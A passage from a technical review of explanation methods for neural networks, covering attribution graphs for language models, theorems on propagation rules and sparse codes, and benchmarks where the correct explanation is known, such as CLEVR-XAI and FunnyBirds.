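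Lindsey and colleagues labelled each atom based on the texts that activated it, then grouped atoms with related meanings and similar roles. In the graph, the word "Dallas" activates a group of atoms for Dallas, which activates a group for Texas. The word "capital" activates atoms that promote naming a capital city. The Texas group and the capital-naming atoms both activate atoms that raise the logit of "Austin". They concluded that the model reasons in two steps but also uses a shortcut.

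They tested this account by changing the groups in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas atoms, the Texas atoms became less active, but the atoms for naming a capital hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the atoms for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals.

In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the atoms for California. They then suppressed the Texas atoms and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt. The model then output "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the state atoms influence the choice of capital, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce Sacramento.

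*ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar two-step circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the result does not seem specific to Claude.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic, because the researchers hold attention weights fixed and keep the feed-forward outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer. Within that range, one atom's direct effect on another has to match the graph. The intervention therefore mainly tests whether indirect effects, such as those from Dallas through Texas to "Austin", also occur in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the output the most important evidence, because their procedure does not guarantee them.

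The interventions are also strong. Setting atoms to zero often doesn't change the output enough, so Ameisen and colleagues set them to negative multiples of their original values. They suspect this is necessary because the atoms capture the mechanism only partly. They usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. This makes the interventions better at showing that an effect exists than at measuring its size.

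An addition problem shows how precise the agreement can be. For "36+59=", the graph from Claude 3.5 Haiku had one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the atoms for a last digit of 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed correct, and the last digit became 8, as if the model had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the atoms for 9 should have given 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

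They also compared graphs with interventions more systematically, removing each atom in turn on 20 prompts and recording how the later atoms changed. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured change was 0.72. This supports using the graph to find atoms that affect one another, but the calculation used absolute values, so it did not test whether the graph had the sign of each effect right.

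A stricter test made the same change in the corrected replacement and the original model, then compared the effects on their activations. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers, particularly in the size of the effects, so we should trust short paths more than long ones. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but seemed to do slightly worse on this test.

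### Prompts on which the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is based on their own judgment rather than a fixed test. They also say that their published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Fixed attention weights cause many of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. In small models, attention heads attend to it because it follows an earlier "Aunt". The problem is worse for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph shows the model copying the letter B from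 the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

Reconstruction errors can also hide the mechanism. One prompt used irregular capitals and misspellings to disguise a request for malware, and Claude refused it. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words. Unusual inputs like this one are often the ones that most need an explanation, but transcoders are likely to do badly on them because they differ from ordinary text.

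A graph of active atoms also omits atoms whose absence matters. Claude has atoms that represent being unable to answer, and atoms for familiar people suppress them. Explaining a confident answer about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these atoms would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without a suitable comparison, the relevant atoms are hard to find among tens of millions of inactive ones.

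Even the active atoms may be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no atom that was active on all of them. They therefore group atoms by hand, which takes time and makes the explanation depend partly on the groups they choose.

### Automatic labels, neurons and images

*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that lets outside researchers make such graphs themselves. The library is also available through the website Neuronpedia. They still need a transcoder for the model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million atoms for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a processor used for AI training.

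*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate the labelling. It uses a language model to write four or five variations of a prompt, changing the people, places or things in it but keeping its structure. Comparing an atom's activity across the variations can help show whether the atom responds to a particular entity or to the structure of the sentence.

*ADAG* groups nodes automatically and describes what activates each group and how the group affects the output. It tests this on the prompts about state capitals and scores its descriptions alongside ones written by people. The language model's score comes from the best of 20 descriptions, which gives it an advantage. The prompts are also a favourable case because researchers had already worked out the circuit by hand.

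*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) questions whether the graphs need sparse codes. If a few neurons are enough, there is no dictionary to train, and there are no reconstruction errors because neurons are the network's own units. Earlier results favour atoms. Marks and colleagues needed far more nodes when they built circuits from neurons, and people rated the neurons much harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues also got better results from transcoders than from neurons, although they expect graphs of neurons to give useful insights too.

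*Deeply Explain CNN Via Hierarchical Decomposition* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) builds a similar hierarchy for image classifiers without sparse codes. The method uses gradients to find the features in a lower layer that support a decision, then repeats the process for each of those features. It works on existing convolutional networks without extra training. But the nodes are the network's own features, so the explanation is unclear when those features are hard to interpret.

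## What has been proved about these explanations

A proof about an explanation method covers only the kind of network and the property that its theorem names.

### Landecker's three theorems

Landecker names three properties that any good explanation method for additive networks should have and proves a theorem about each for networks in which no node has the value zero.

The theorem about features states that if the classifier computes Y = f₁(Z₁) + … + fₘ(Zₘ), then the contribution of feature Zᵢ is exactly fᵢ(Zᵢ). The proof is immediate because the additive rule was derived from this requirement.

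The conservation theorem states that the contributions in every layer sum to the score. Under the additive rule, the numerators of a node's shares add up to the node's value, so the shares sum to 1 and the total stays the same in each layer down from Y.

Both theorems hold for any network of additive nodes, but they don't rule out absurd explanations. For example, the network V = x₁ − x₂, Y = V + 1 is additive, and its contributions of about 202 and −201 satisfy both theorems.

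The remaining property is trustworthiness, Landecker's word for faithfulness. Proving it seems to require already knowing the network's logic, so he uses linear networks, where the correct contributions can be found another way. If every node computes a weighted sum without a constant, substitution reduces the whole network to a single sum, Y = γ₁x₁ + … + γₙxₙ, and the contribution of input i must be γᵢxᵢ. He proves that contribution propagation through all the layers gives the same numbers.

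The proof works down from the top. Suppose node Vⱼ contributes αⱼVⱼ to the score, and its child Uᵢ enters it with weight βⱼᵢ. The child then receives

(βⱼᵢUᵢ / Vⱼ) × αⱼVⱼ = αⱼβⱼᵢUᵢ

Summing this over the child's parents gives Uᵢ multiplied by the sum of αⱼβⱼᵢ. Substituting the formulas for the Vⱼ into the formula for Y gives Uᵢ the same weight, so the two methods agree in this layer and, by the same step, in the next one down.

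The positive-only rule fails this test. In the worked network that reduces to Y = x₁ − 2x₂, the contributions for the input (3, 1) are 3 and −2. Applied at both layers, the positive-only rule gives x₁ the whole score of 1 and x₂ nothing. Its result also depends on the network's wiring. A network with W₁ = x₁ + x₂, W₂ = 3x₂ and Y = W₁ − W₂ computes the same function, but the positive-only rule now passes the whole score to W₁ and divides it into 0.75 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. This gives x₂ a positive contribution even though it lowered the score. The additive rule gives 3 and −2 in both networks.

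Landecker has no counterpart of this theorem for additive networks in general. He writes that he lacks a statement to prove, since layers of additive functions don't usually combine into one additive function. For example, V = x₁ + x₂ and Y = V² are both additive nodes, but Y = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² contains a product that depends on both inputs. For the input (1, 2), the score is 9, and the additive rule assigns 3 to x₁ and 6 to x₂. This amounts to splitting the product term equally between the inputs, which is reasonable but not required by any theorem here.

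A ReLU network without biases is a partial exception. It is linear in a small enough region around an input, so the theorem applies there, but the theorem doesn't show whether this local function is the one people want explained.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Conservation allows even more explanations than the example with 202 suggests. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) call an explanation "consistent" if it conserves the score and contains no negative contributions. They then give two consistent explanations that are useless. One spreads the score evenly over all the pixels, so that a face score of +4 on an image of 256 × 256 pixels becomes about 0.00006 per pixel. The other gives the entire score to the first pixel. Both depend only on the network's final score. They conclude that in practice nobody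 can list all the properties a meaningful explanation should have, and that the remaining properties have to come from the choice of algorithm.

Their algorithm starts from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and slopes there. They choose a root point x̃, an input at which the score is zero, and write

f(x) = Σ (∂f/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + higher-order terms

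Each term of the sum is the contribution of one pixel. A good root point resembles the image but lacks the object. In one illustration, the image x is a photograph of a building and the root point x̃ is the same photograph with the building blurred, so the two differ only in the building's pixels.

For a deep network, finding such a point is slow and may fail, so deep Taylor decomposition expands one node at a time. Each node gets its own root point, which is a setting of its inputs that makes its value zero. The choice of root point determines the propagation rule. The table shows this for the node V₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ in the worked network, with input (3, 1) and value 5.

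| Root point | Contributions of x₁ and x₂ to V₁ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6 and −1 | Basic |
| (0.5, 1) | 5 and 0 | Positive-only |
| (1, 2) | 4 and 1 | Squared weights |
| (53, 106) | −100 and 105 | None in use |

V₁ is zero at all four points, and every pair of contributions sums to 5. Any two numbers that sum to 5 correspond to some root point of this node.

Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice to root points that are near the input and are themselves possible inputs. If inputs can be any real numbers, the nearest root gives the rule with squared weights. If inputs can't be negative, as after a ReLU, the nearest root is hard to find in general, so they search only along the line on which the inputs with positive weights shrink towards zero by the same factor. This gives the positive-only rule. In the table, this search finds (0.5, 1), which is 2.5 from the input.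 The point (1, 2) is closer, at 2.24, and also has no negative entries, so using the nearest root would have given a different rule.

The three rules designed this way (squared weights, positive-only and the pixel-layer rule) are provably consistent for networks with a single ReLU layer whose outputs are summed and whose biases are zero or negative. But the even spread is also consistent.

In a ReLU network, an expansion is exact only if its root point lies in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) prove in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge these regions. Requiring biases to be zero or negative does not remove this restriction either. For example, ReLU(x − 1) and its slope are both zero at x = 0, so an expansion around 0 cannot account for the value of 2 at x = 3.

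Their main objection to deep Taylor decomposition covers two cases. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root point, even though the method was developed partly because gradients are noisy. If the root points move with the input, as they do under the positive-only rule, the formula for the next layer down contains the rate at which they move. The theory hardly restricts this rate, so one can choose it to produce any explanation.

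They also tested the version used in practice, running 1,000 random inputs through a random network with three layers of ten nodes. None of the four rules they tried kept all its root points in the input's linear region, and at some root points the network's output was the same as at the original input. One untrained network is enough to refute a general claim, but this test doesn't measure how large the resulting errors are in a trained image classifier.

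One could answer that Montavon and colleagues never claimed uniqueness, since they said openly that the algorithm has to supply what the listed properties leave out. This defends the 2015 paper better than it defends later users of the method, who cited the theory as a reason to trust the explanations. The critique removes that reason, but showing that a particular rule gives wrong answers requires other evidence.

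### Products of non-negative shares

There is such evidence for the positive-only rule. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) treats the shares between two layers as a matrix with one column for each parent. Passing contributions down through the network multiplies them by one such matrix after another. Under the positive-only rule, no matrix has a negative entry.

In a small example, every layer has two nodes. One parent always passes 0.7 of its contribution to the left child and 0.3 to the right, and the other passes 0.4 and 0.6. The table shows two explanations at each layer going down, one starting with a contribution of 1 at the "cat" node and the other with 1 at the "dog" node.

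| Layers passed | Explanation of "cat" | Explanation of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer mixes the contributions, and this mixing cannot be undone without negative shares. After five layers the two explanations are almost identical, so they barely depend on which class we are explaining.

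Sixt and colleagues prove this for a sequence of non-negative matrices that converges to a limit. Their theorem excludes limits in which a column is all zeros or two columns are orthogonal, meaning that two parents share no children. In all other cases the product converges to a matrix of rank one, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector c. Multiplying this matrix by any contributions gives a multiple of c, so the upper layers can change only the overall size or sign of the explanation, and software usually rescales the picture before showing it. The vector c still depends on the image, because the shares do, so the pictures still follow the image's outlines.

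Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence gets in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer classifier, using 200 validation images for each. In one test they compared the explanation of the correct class with that of a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical pictures. Methods that converge scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the positive-only rule produced practically the same picture for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

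In another test, the researchers propagated two vectors of random numbers down from an upper layer in place of the real contributions and measured the cosine similarity of the results. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method tested except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, though the alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. In the six-layer network, the positive-only rule's median similarity was above 0.999999. The explanations from the converging methods also barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights of later layers.

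Which rules escape depends mostly on whether negative shares survive.

- The basic rule escapes because it equals the gradient times the input in these networks, and the gradient does not converge. The additive rule of contribution propagation escapes on such networks for the same reason.
- DeepLIFT, in the version they tested, tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other at every linear layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too.
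- The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 has negative shares, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, yet it converged in the measurements. Larger values can prevent convergence but make the pictures noisy.
- The gamma rule also keeps negative shares and lies outside the theorem, though it approaches the positive-only rule as γ grows.

Mixing rules helps only partly. When the basic rule was used in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, explanations of VGG-16 changed with the class, but mainly in the brightness of whole areas. Sixt and Landgraf describe this as rescaling a fixed picture on a coarse grid, for example one of 8 × 8 cells. In ResNet-50, the mixture didn't prevent the convergence even across the image, because the last convolutional layers are so small that a few of them connect almost every position to every other.

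The 2013 rules for HMAX never produce negative shares either. But in two of HMAX's four layers, each node passes its whole contribution to one winner. Two nodes with different winners have orthogonal columns. The theorem excludes this case, so we can't conclude that HMAX explanations lose their information in this way.

Arras, Osman and Samek defended the positive-only rule in 2022. On artificial scenes with questions about them, it highlighted the objects the questions were about, and they suggested that the convergence might matter mainly in networks with very many layers. The result for six layers is evidence against this. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network and compared 1,000 explanations. The explanations looked the same for a wrong answer as for the right one, but changed when the question changed. This network combines the question with the image features before its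 last layers, so the question can affect the explanation through the activations. The rule can therefore highlight the right object without explaining why the network answered "cube" rather than "sphere".

The rank-one argument may not fully explain this insensitivity. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) attributes it to an alignment between the explanation and the input that builds up from layer to layer. On this account, a change to the weights does alter the explanation if it destroys the alignment.

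### An impossibility theorem

The gradient and integrated gradients avoid the convergence problem, but integrated gradients has a different limitation. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether contributions can show what would happen if an input changed a little. For example, a rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or someone checking a medical classifier whether a watermark on the X-ray affects the classifier's output.

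The theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions sum to f(x) minus the average output on a baseline, which can be one reference input or a whole data set. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

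There are also two assumptions about the setting. First, the input in question must be able to vary over an interval around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, as a black reference image normally does. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to continue any local behaviour in many piecewise linear ways, which ReLU networks of reasonable size can do.

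Under these conditions, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user who sees only the contributions can't generally do better than random guessing. They judge the user by the worst case among the models that fit each of two possible answers, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls".

A complete method can give an input the same contribution in two models that respond in opposite directions to a small increase in that input. For example, let A(x) = x and B(x) = min(4x, 6 − 2x). Both are 0 at the reference x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, so a complete method must give x a contribution of 2 in both, but raising x slightly from 2 raises A and lowers B. A contribution of zero also doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to x. The model min(x, 2 − x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 2, so x contributes nothing at x = 2, although the output falls as soon as x grows. With more inputs, one can add such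 functions together, and linearity ensures that the same problem arises for each input separately.

This kind of inference occurs in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers interpreted near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit.

The theorem covers the methods in this field unevenly.

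| Method | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, SHAP | Yes | Complete and linear |
| Gradient, gradient times input | No | Not complete |
| LRP, DeepLIFT, contribution propagation | Not directly | Results can depend on the wiring as well as on the function |
| Atoms with a linear read-out | No | The model is linear in the atoms |

We can instead test the propagation methods on the example with A and B. A ReLU network can compute B as 4x − ReLU(6x − 6). If the biases keep their shares, the basic rule gives x a contribution of −4 at x = 2 and leaves 6 with the bias. The negative sign is correct, since B is falling there. If the rule redistributes the bias's share so that the input contributions sum to the score, x gets 2, as it does in A. DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 and Landecker's additive rule also give 2 in both models. Any method that requires the input contributions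 to sum to the score must give the full score to x, because x is the only input.

A contribution of 2 correctly measures how much the output changed between the reference and the input, but it is a poor guide to how the output will respond to further changes in the input. To answer that second question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and evaluating the model repeatedly. Here, computing B at 2.1 gives the answer directly, 1.8. Their worst case might be rare in practice, but they also report failures on average over a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard data sets.

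Other impossibility results apply when inputs are correlated. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that contributions of single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs include one correlated group, and that contributions of whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of inputs that nearly duplicate each other. Training can produce equally good models that rely on different duplicates, so a ranking that is faithful to each model must change between models. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong for some models or leave the duplicates unranked.

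### When a sparse code is unique

Unlike explanations through pixels, explanations through atoms depend on which code is used. Two different codes that rebuild the same data give two different lists of contributions, and both lists can be arithmetically correct.

A standard condition rules this out by limiting how much the atoms overlap. Scale all atoms to length 1. The coherence μ of the dictionary is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms. If a code with s atoms rebuilds the data exactly, and

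s < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then no other code with s or fewer atoms does so.

To see why, suppose two different codes with at most s atoms each rebuild the same data. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2s atoms that adds up to zero. If the largest coefficient in this combination has size c, the other atoms, at most 2s − 1 of them, must cancel c in the direction of that coefficient's atom. Each can cancel at most μc, so (2s − 1)μ must be at least 1, which contradicts the condition.

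The atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a coherence of 0.6. The limit is then ½(1 + 1.67) = 1.33, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for codes with a single atom. The condition is stricter than necessary here. Codes that use both atoms are also unique, because the atoms point in different directions in a plane and can rebuild each point in only one way.

When a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, different codes can represent the same input, and the guarantee covers only codes with few atoms. Landecker's dictionary had 1,000 atoms for 400 pixels. The Welch bound, a geometric result, shows that no dictionary of that size can have a coherence below about 0.039. The guarantee therefore covers codes of at most 13 atoms, but Landecker allowed up to 200.

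Compressed sensing theory offers a more generous guarantee. As O'Neill and colleagues summarise it, data with M dimensions can determine a code with K active atoms out of N if M is larger than roughly K · log(N/K). The dictionary must have the restricted isometry property, meaning that any combination of a few atoms has nearly the same length as its code. Random dictionaries usually have this property, but trained dictionaries aren't random, and nobody knows a fast way to check a given large dictionary for it.

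An encoder may not find the code even if it is unique. A one-step encoder failed on the three atoms 120 degrees apart, and O'Neill and colleagues prove that such an encoder fails on some codes whenever there are more atoms than dimensions and at least two atoms can be active together. Before its ReLU, the encoder only multiplies by a matrix, so it can be right for every pair of atoms only if no atom changes another's coefficient. With N atoms, this requires N independent directions, but the data have only M dimensions. O'Neill and colleagues state that adding constants to the encoder doesn't remove the problem.

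This result covers only the worst case, so an encoder can still be right most of the time. O'Neill and colleagues discuss earlier proofs that encoders recover most codes with high probability if the codes are random and the encoder's weights start close to the true dictionary. The argument also doesn't apply to encoders with several steps, because they can correct an initial guess.

All these guarantees take the dictionary as given. A second dictionary trained on the same activations can have its own unique code for the same input, with different atoms and different contributions, and none of the theorems establishes which of the two codes corresponds to steps in the network's computation.

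## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

Researchers can also test an explanation method on a task where they know the right explanation. They generate data in which only certain inputs reveal the label, train a network on the data, and check whether the method assigns the contributions to those inputs.

Checking an explanation against a known answer works only if the network relies on the inputs the researchers expect. Suppose every image contains either an upright V or an inverted V. A network could detect only the upright V and treat its absence as a sign of the other class. A correct explanation would then assign no contribution to the pixels of an inverted V, but a researcher who expected to see both shapes highlighted would conclude that the explanation was wrong.

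### Drawn shapes

Landecker tested contribution propagation on upright and inverted V shapes, with 20 training images per class. Each image had one shape at a random position, rotated by up to 5 degrees and resized by up to 20 percent, on a background of random noise. The network, the simplified relative of HMAX that uses weighted sums and maxima, had one stored pattern for each shape.

The test images contained both shapes among several distractors, so neither label was correct. The pixels of the upright V received positive contributions, those of the inverted V received negative ones, and the rest received none. The colouring was blotchy, partly because some C1 nodes have more parents than others and because an S1 node receives nothing if one of its neighbours has a larger value.

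Landecker and colleagues ran a similar test on HMAX itself, using an L and an inverted L with ten training images per class. The two stored patterns came from the corners of the two shapes. Each test image had nine shapes in a 3 × 3 grid, including one L and one inverted L. Every score was close to zero, and the explanations showed that this was because positive contributions around the L nearly cancelled negative ones around the inverted L.

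This network must have relied on both shapes. Its two features are never negative and its classifier has no constant term, so it can produce both positive and negative scores only if one feature has a positive weight and the other a negative weight.

The researchers judged these maps by eye, without a numerical score or a rival method. The HMAX test is also fairly easy to pass. Each stored pattern passes its whole contribution to one S2 node, and the network's settings imply that this node depends on a window of about 43 × 43 pixels in a 256 × 256 image. If the window lies over the right corner, the map looks right no matter how the rules divide the contribution inside it. A rule that gave equal shares to all 392 inputs of the S2 node would probably have passed. The experiment therefore supports the rule for maxima much more than the radial basis rule, which needed experimental support because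 no theorem covers it.

### Questions about rendered scenes

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) scored explanations instead of judging them by eye. The paper is an early version of their 2022 work, which defended the positive-only rule. They generated 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 objects of different shapes, colours, sizes and materials on a grey surface. A simple question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" concerns one object, so the contributions should fall on that object's pixels. The network answered 98.2 percent of the 39,761 simple questions correctly, and the researchers scored explanations only for correct answers.

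Mass accuracy is the sum of the contributions on the object divided by the sum over the whole image. Rank accuracy uses only the order of the pixels. For an object that covers 500 pixels, rank accuracy is the fraction of the 500 highest-ranked pixels that lie on it. The last column of the table gives the mass accuracy when contributions on any object count as correct.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
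|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best combination of rules | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Positive-only rule in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP worked best with the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and the pixel-layer rule at the input layer. When integrated gradients missed the target, it mostly highlighted other objects rather than the background.

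Sixt and Landgraf found that the positive-only rule's explanations depend on the question rather than the answer. The rule's high score is consistent with this finding, because this benchmark tests only whether an explanation highlights the object in the question.

The comparison also depends on tuning. For each method, Arras and colleagues tried several variants and ten ways of combining the three colour channels, and reported the best result on the same benchmark. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 when the reference image had the average colour of the data, but only 0.27 when it was black. Someone explaining an ordinary network could not check which setting works better in this way, because the right explanation is unknown.

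The ways of combining the channels that gave the highest mass accuracy all squared the contributions. Squaring gives more weight to large values. If the target has a contribution of 3 and the rest of the image has 1, squaring raises the mass accuracy from 3/4 to 9/10. Squaring also removes the signs, so the test does not show whether a method distinguishes supporting evidence from opposing evidence.

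Even in an artificial scene, the right explanation can be unclear. To find the objects that are the same size as a small brown sphere, the network has to locate the sphere and examine the others. Arras and colleagues therefore scored complex questions against several sets of objects. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82 when only uniquely identified objects such as the sphere counted, and 0.91 when every object selected at some step of the question counted. The score for integrated gradients rose from 0.67 to 0.87, so the gap between the methods depends heavily on which objects count.

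The network might also have inferred an object's shape from its shadow, which the researchers did not count as part of the object. But a shadow doesn't reveal colour, and LRP scored 0.87 on colour questions alone, close to its overall result. This suggests that shadows had little effect on the scores.

### Birds with removable parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured how much the network relied on each part of a bird instead of assuming which parts matter. They rendered cartoon birds of 50 invented species, each defined by its combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. To measure the beak's importance, for example, they rendered the same scene without it and recorded how far the score fell.

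Ordinary removal tests can distort a network's output because the altered images are unlike any in its training data. To avoid this, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth removed random parts from half of the training images. When they removed background objects one at a time, at least 99 percent of the removals lowered the score by less than 5 percent in almost all of their networks, so the background was not an important cue.

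To test a pixel explanation, they summed the contributions within each of the five parts, then compared the parts' ranking by this sum with their ranking by score drop. They rescaled the rank correlation so that 1 means the same order, 0.5 no correlation and 0 the reverse order. The table gives the results for two convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
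|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE (averages over randomly masked images) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Chefer LRP (a variant for transformers) | – | – | 0.74 |

The best result, 0.79, corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. On the transformer, gradient times input was almost uncorrelated with the measured importance.

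The benchmark also included a ResNet-50 without biases. In such a network, integrated gradients with a zero reference gives the same contributions as Landecker's additive rule. Hesse and colleagues' score of 0.60 for this network, which is not a strong result, is therefore also evidence about contribution propagation.

Most methods did better at telling classes apart. The test used two other species that each shared two different parts with the bird in the image. The explanation for each species should give more credit to the parts it shares with that bird. Random contributions would score about 0.5. Integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 0.98, and Chefer LRP scored 0.95. Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on VGG-16 but only 0.48 on the transformer.

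Grad-CAM was the worst method on CLEVR-XAI but among the best on FunnyBirds with VGG-16. The benchmarks use different networks, and FunnyBirds sums contributions over whole parts, while CLEVR-XAI scores individual pixels. A method's rank on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on the other.

Removing one part at a time has the same weakness here as in occlusion. If the tail and the beak are each enough to identify the species, both can look unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified model in which each part acts separately. They partly address this with another test, which accepts any set of parts that is enough to identify the species.

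### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also plant a spurious cue in ordinary data. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a protocol that Bastings and colleagues developed for text classifiers. They insert words or tokens that predict the label, train a model, verify that the model uses them, and check whether the explanation ranks them near the top.

Verifying that the model uses the planted word is essential, because it may ignore the word if the rest of the text is informative enough. One way is to insert the word into texts of the other class and see whether the predicted label changes. If it does, we know the model relies on the word, which we can't learn from passages marked by human readers. But we still don't know how much of the remaining score each of the other words should receive, so the test covers only the top of the ranking.

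*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses shortcuts to compare explanation methods for transformers. It finds that shortcuts can change both what attention heads attend to and how strongly their outputs favour one label. It introduces head-based token attribution, which identifies the relevant heads and divides their effect among the words. It compares this method with integrated gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text. Because the researchers designed the new method around how their models process shortcuts, a good result on this task would not show that it explains ordinary predictions well.

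### Grammar as an answer key

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* uses real sentences in which grammar determines the right explanation. An English verb must agree with its subject, so an explanation of why a model prefers "are" to "is" should highlight the subject. The benchmark has about 29,000 examples, and the quantity explained is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. The table shows how often a token of the subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens for correct predictions.

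| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| LRP, attention weights constant | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random ranking | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

ALTI-Logit also divides the logit among the tokens, but it doesn't trace the contributions of feed-forward blocks back to earlier tokens. It did best on GPT-2, while AttnLRP did best on Llama. The same was true of larger versions of both models. The researchers could not explain the difference, since the models have mostly similar components. Gradient times input beat a random ranking on BERT and Llama, but not on GPT-2 small.

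A rule that works well for one kind of network can fail on another. Both LRP variants in this benchmark use the epsilon rule for linear layers, but using it in every layer gave very poor results on CLEVR-XAI.

Wrong labels can change the scores considerably. An earlier benchmark by Ferrando and colleagues always treated the first subject in the sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to another subject. On GPT-2 small, ALTI-Logit scored about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with corrected ones. The score is the average, over examples, of one divided by the rank of the subject's highest-ranked token.

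Even with correct labels, the answer key is valid only if the model relies on the words marked as correct. In "these old keys are", the word "these" already shows that the subject is plural. A model that relied on "these" would choose the correct verb form, but a faithful explanation would highlight "these", which the benchmark counts as wrong.

Testing a network whose computation is known avoids this assumption. One way to get such a network is to set its weights by hand, as in the small network that reduces to Y = x₁ − 2x₂, but it is hard to make one this way that resembles a trained language model.

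### Recovering known atoms

For sparse codes, the equivalent test starts with a known dictionary. Researchers choose the atoms, add up a few at a time to create artificial activations, train a sparse autoencoder on those activations, and compare the atoms it learns with the true ones.

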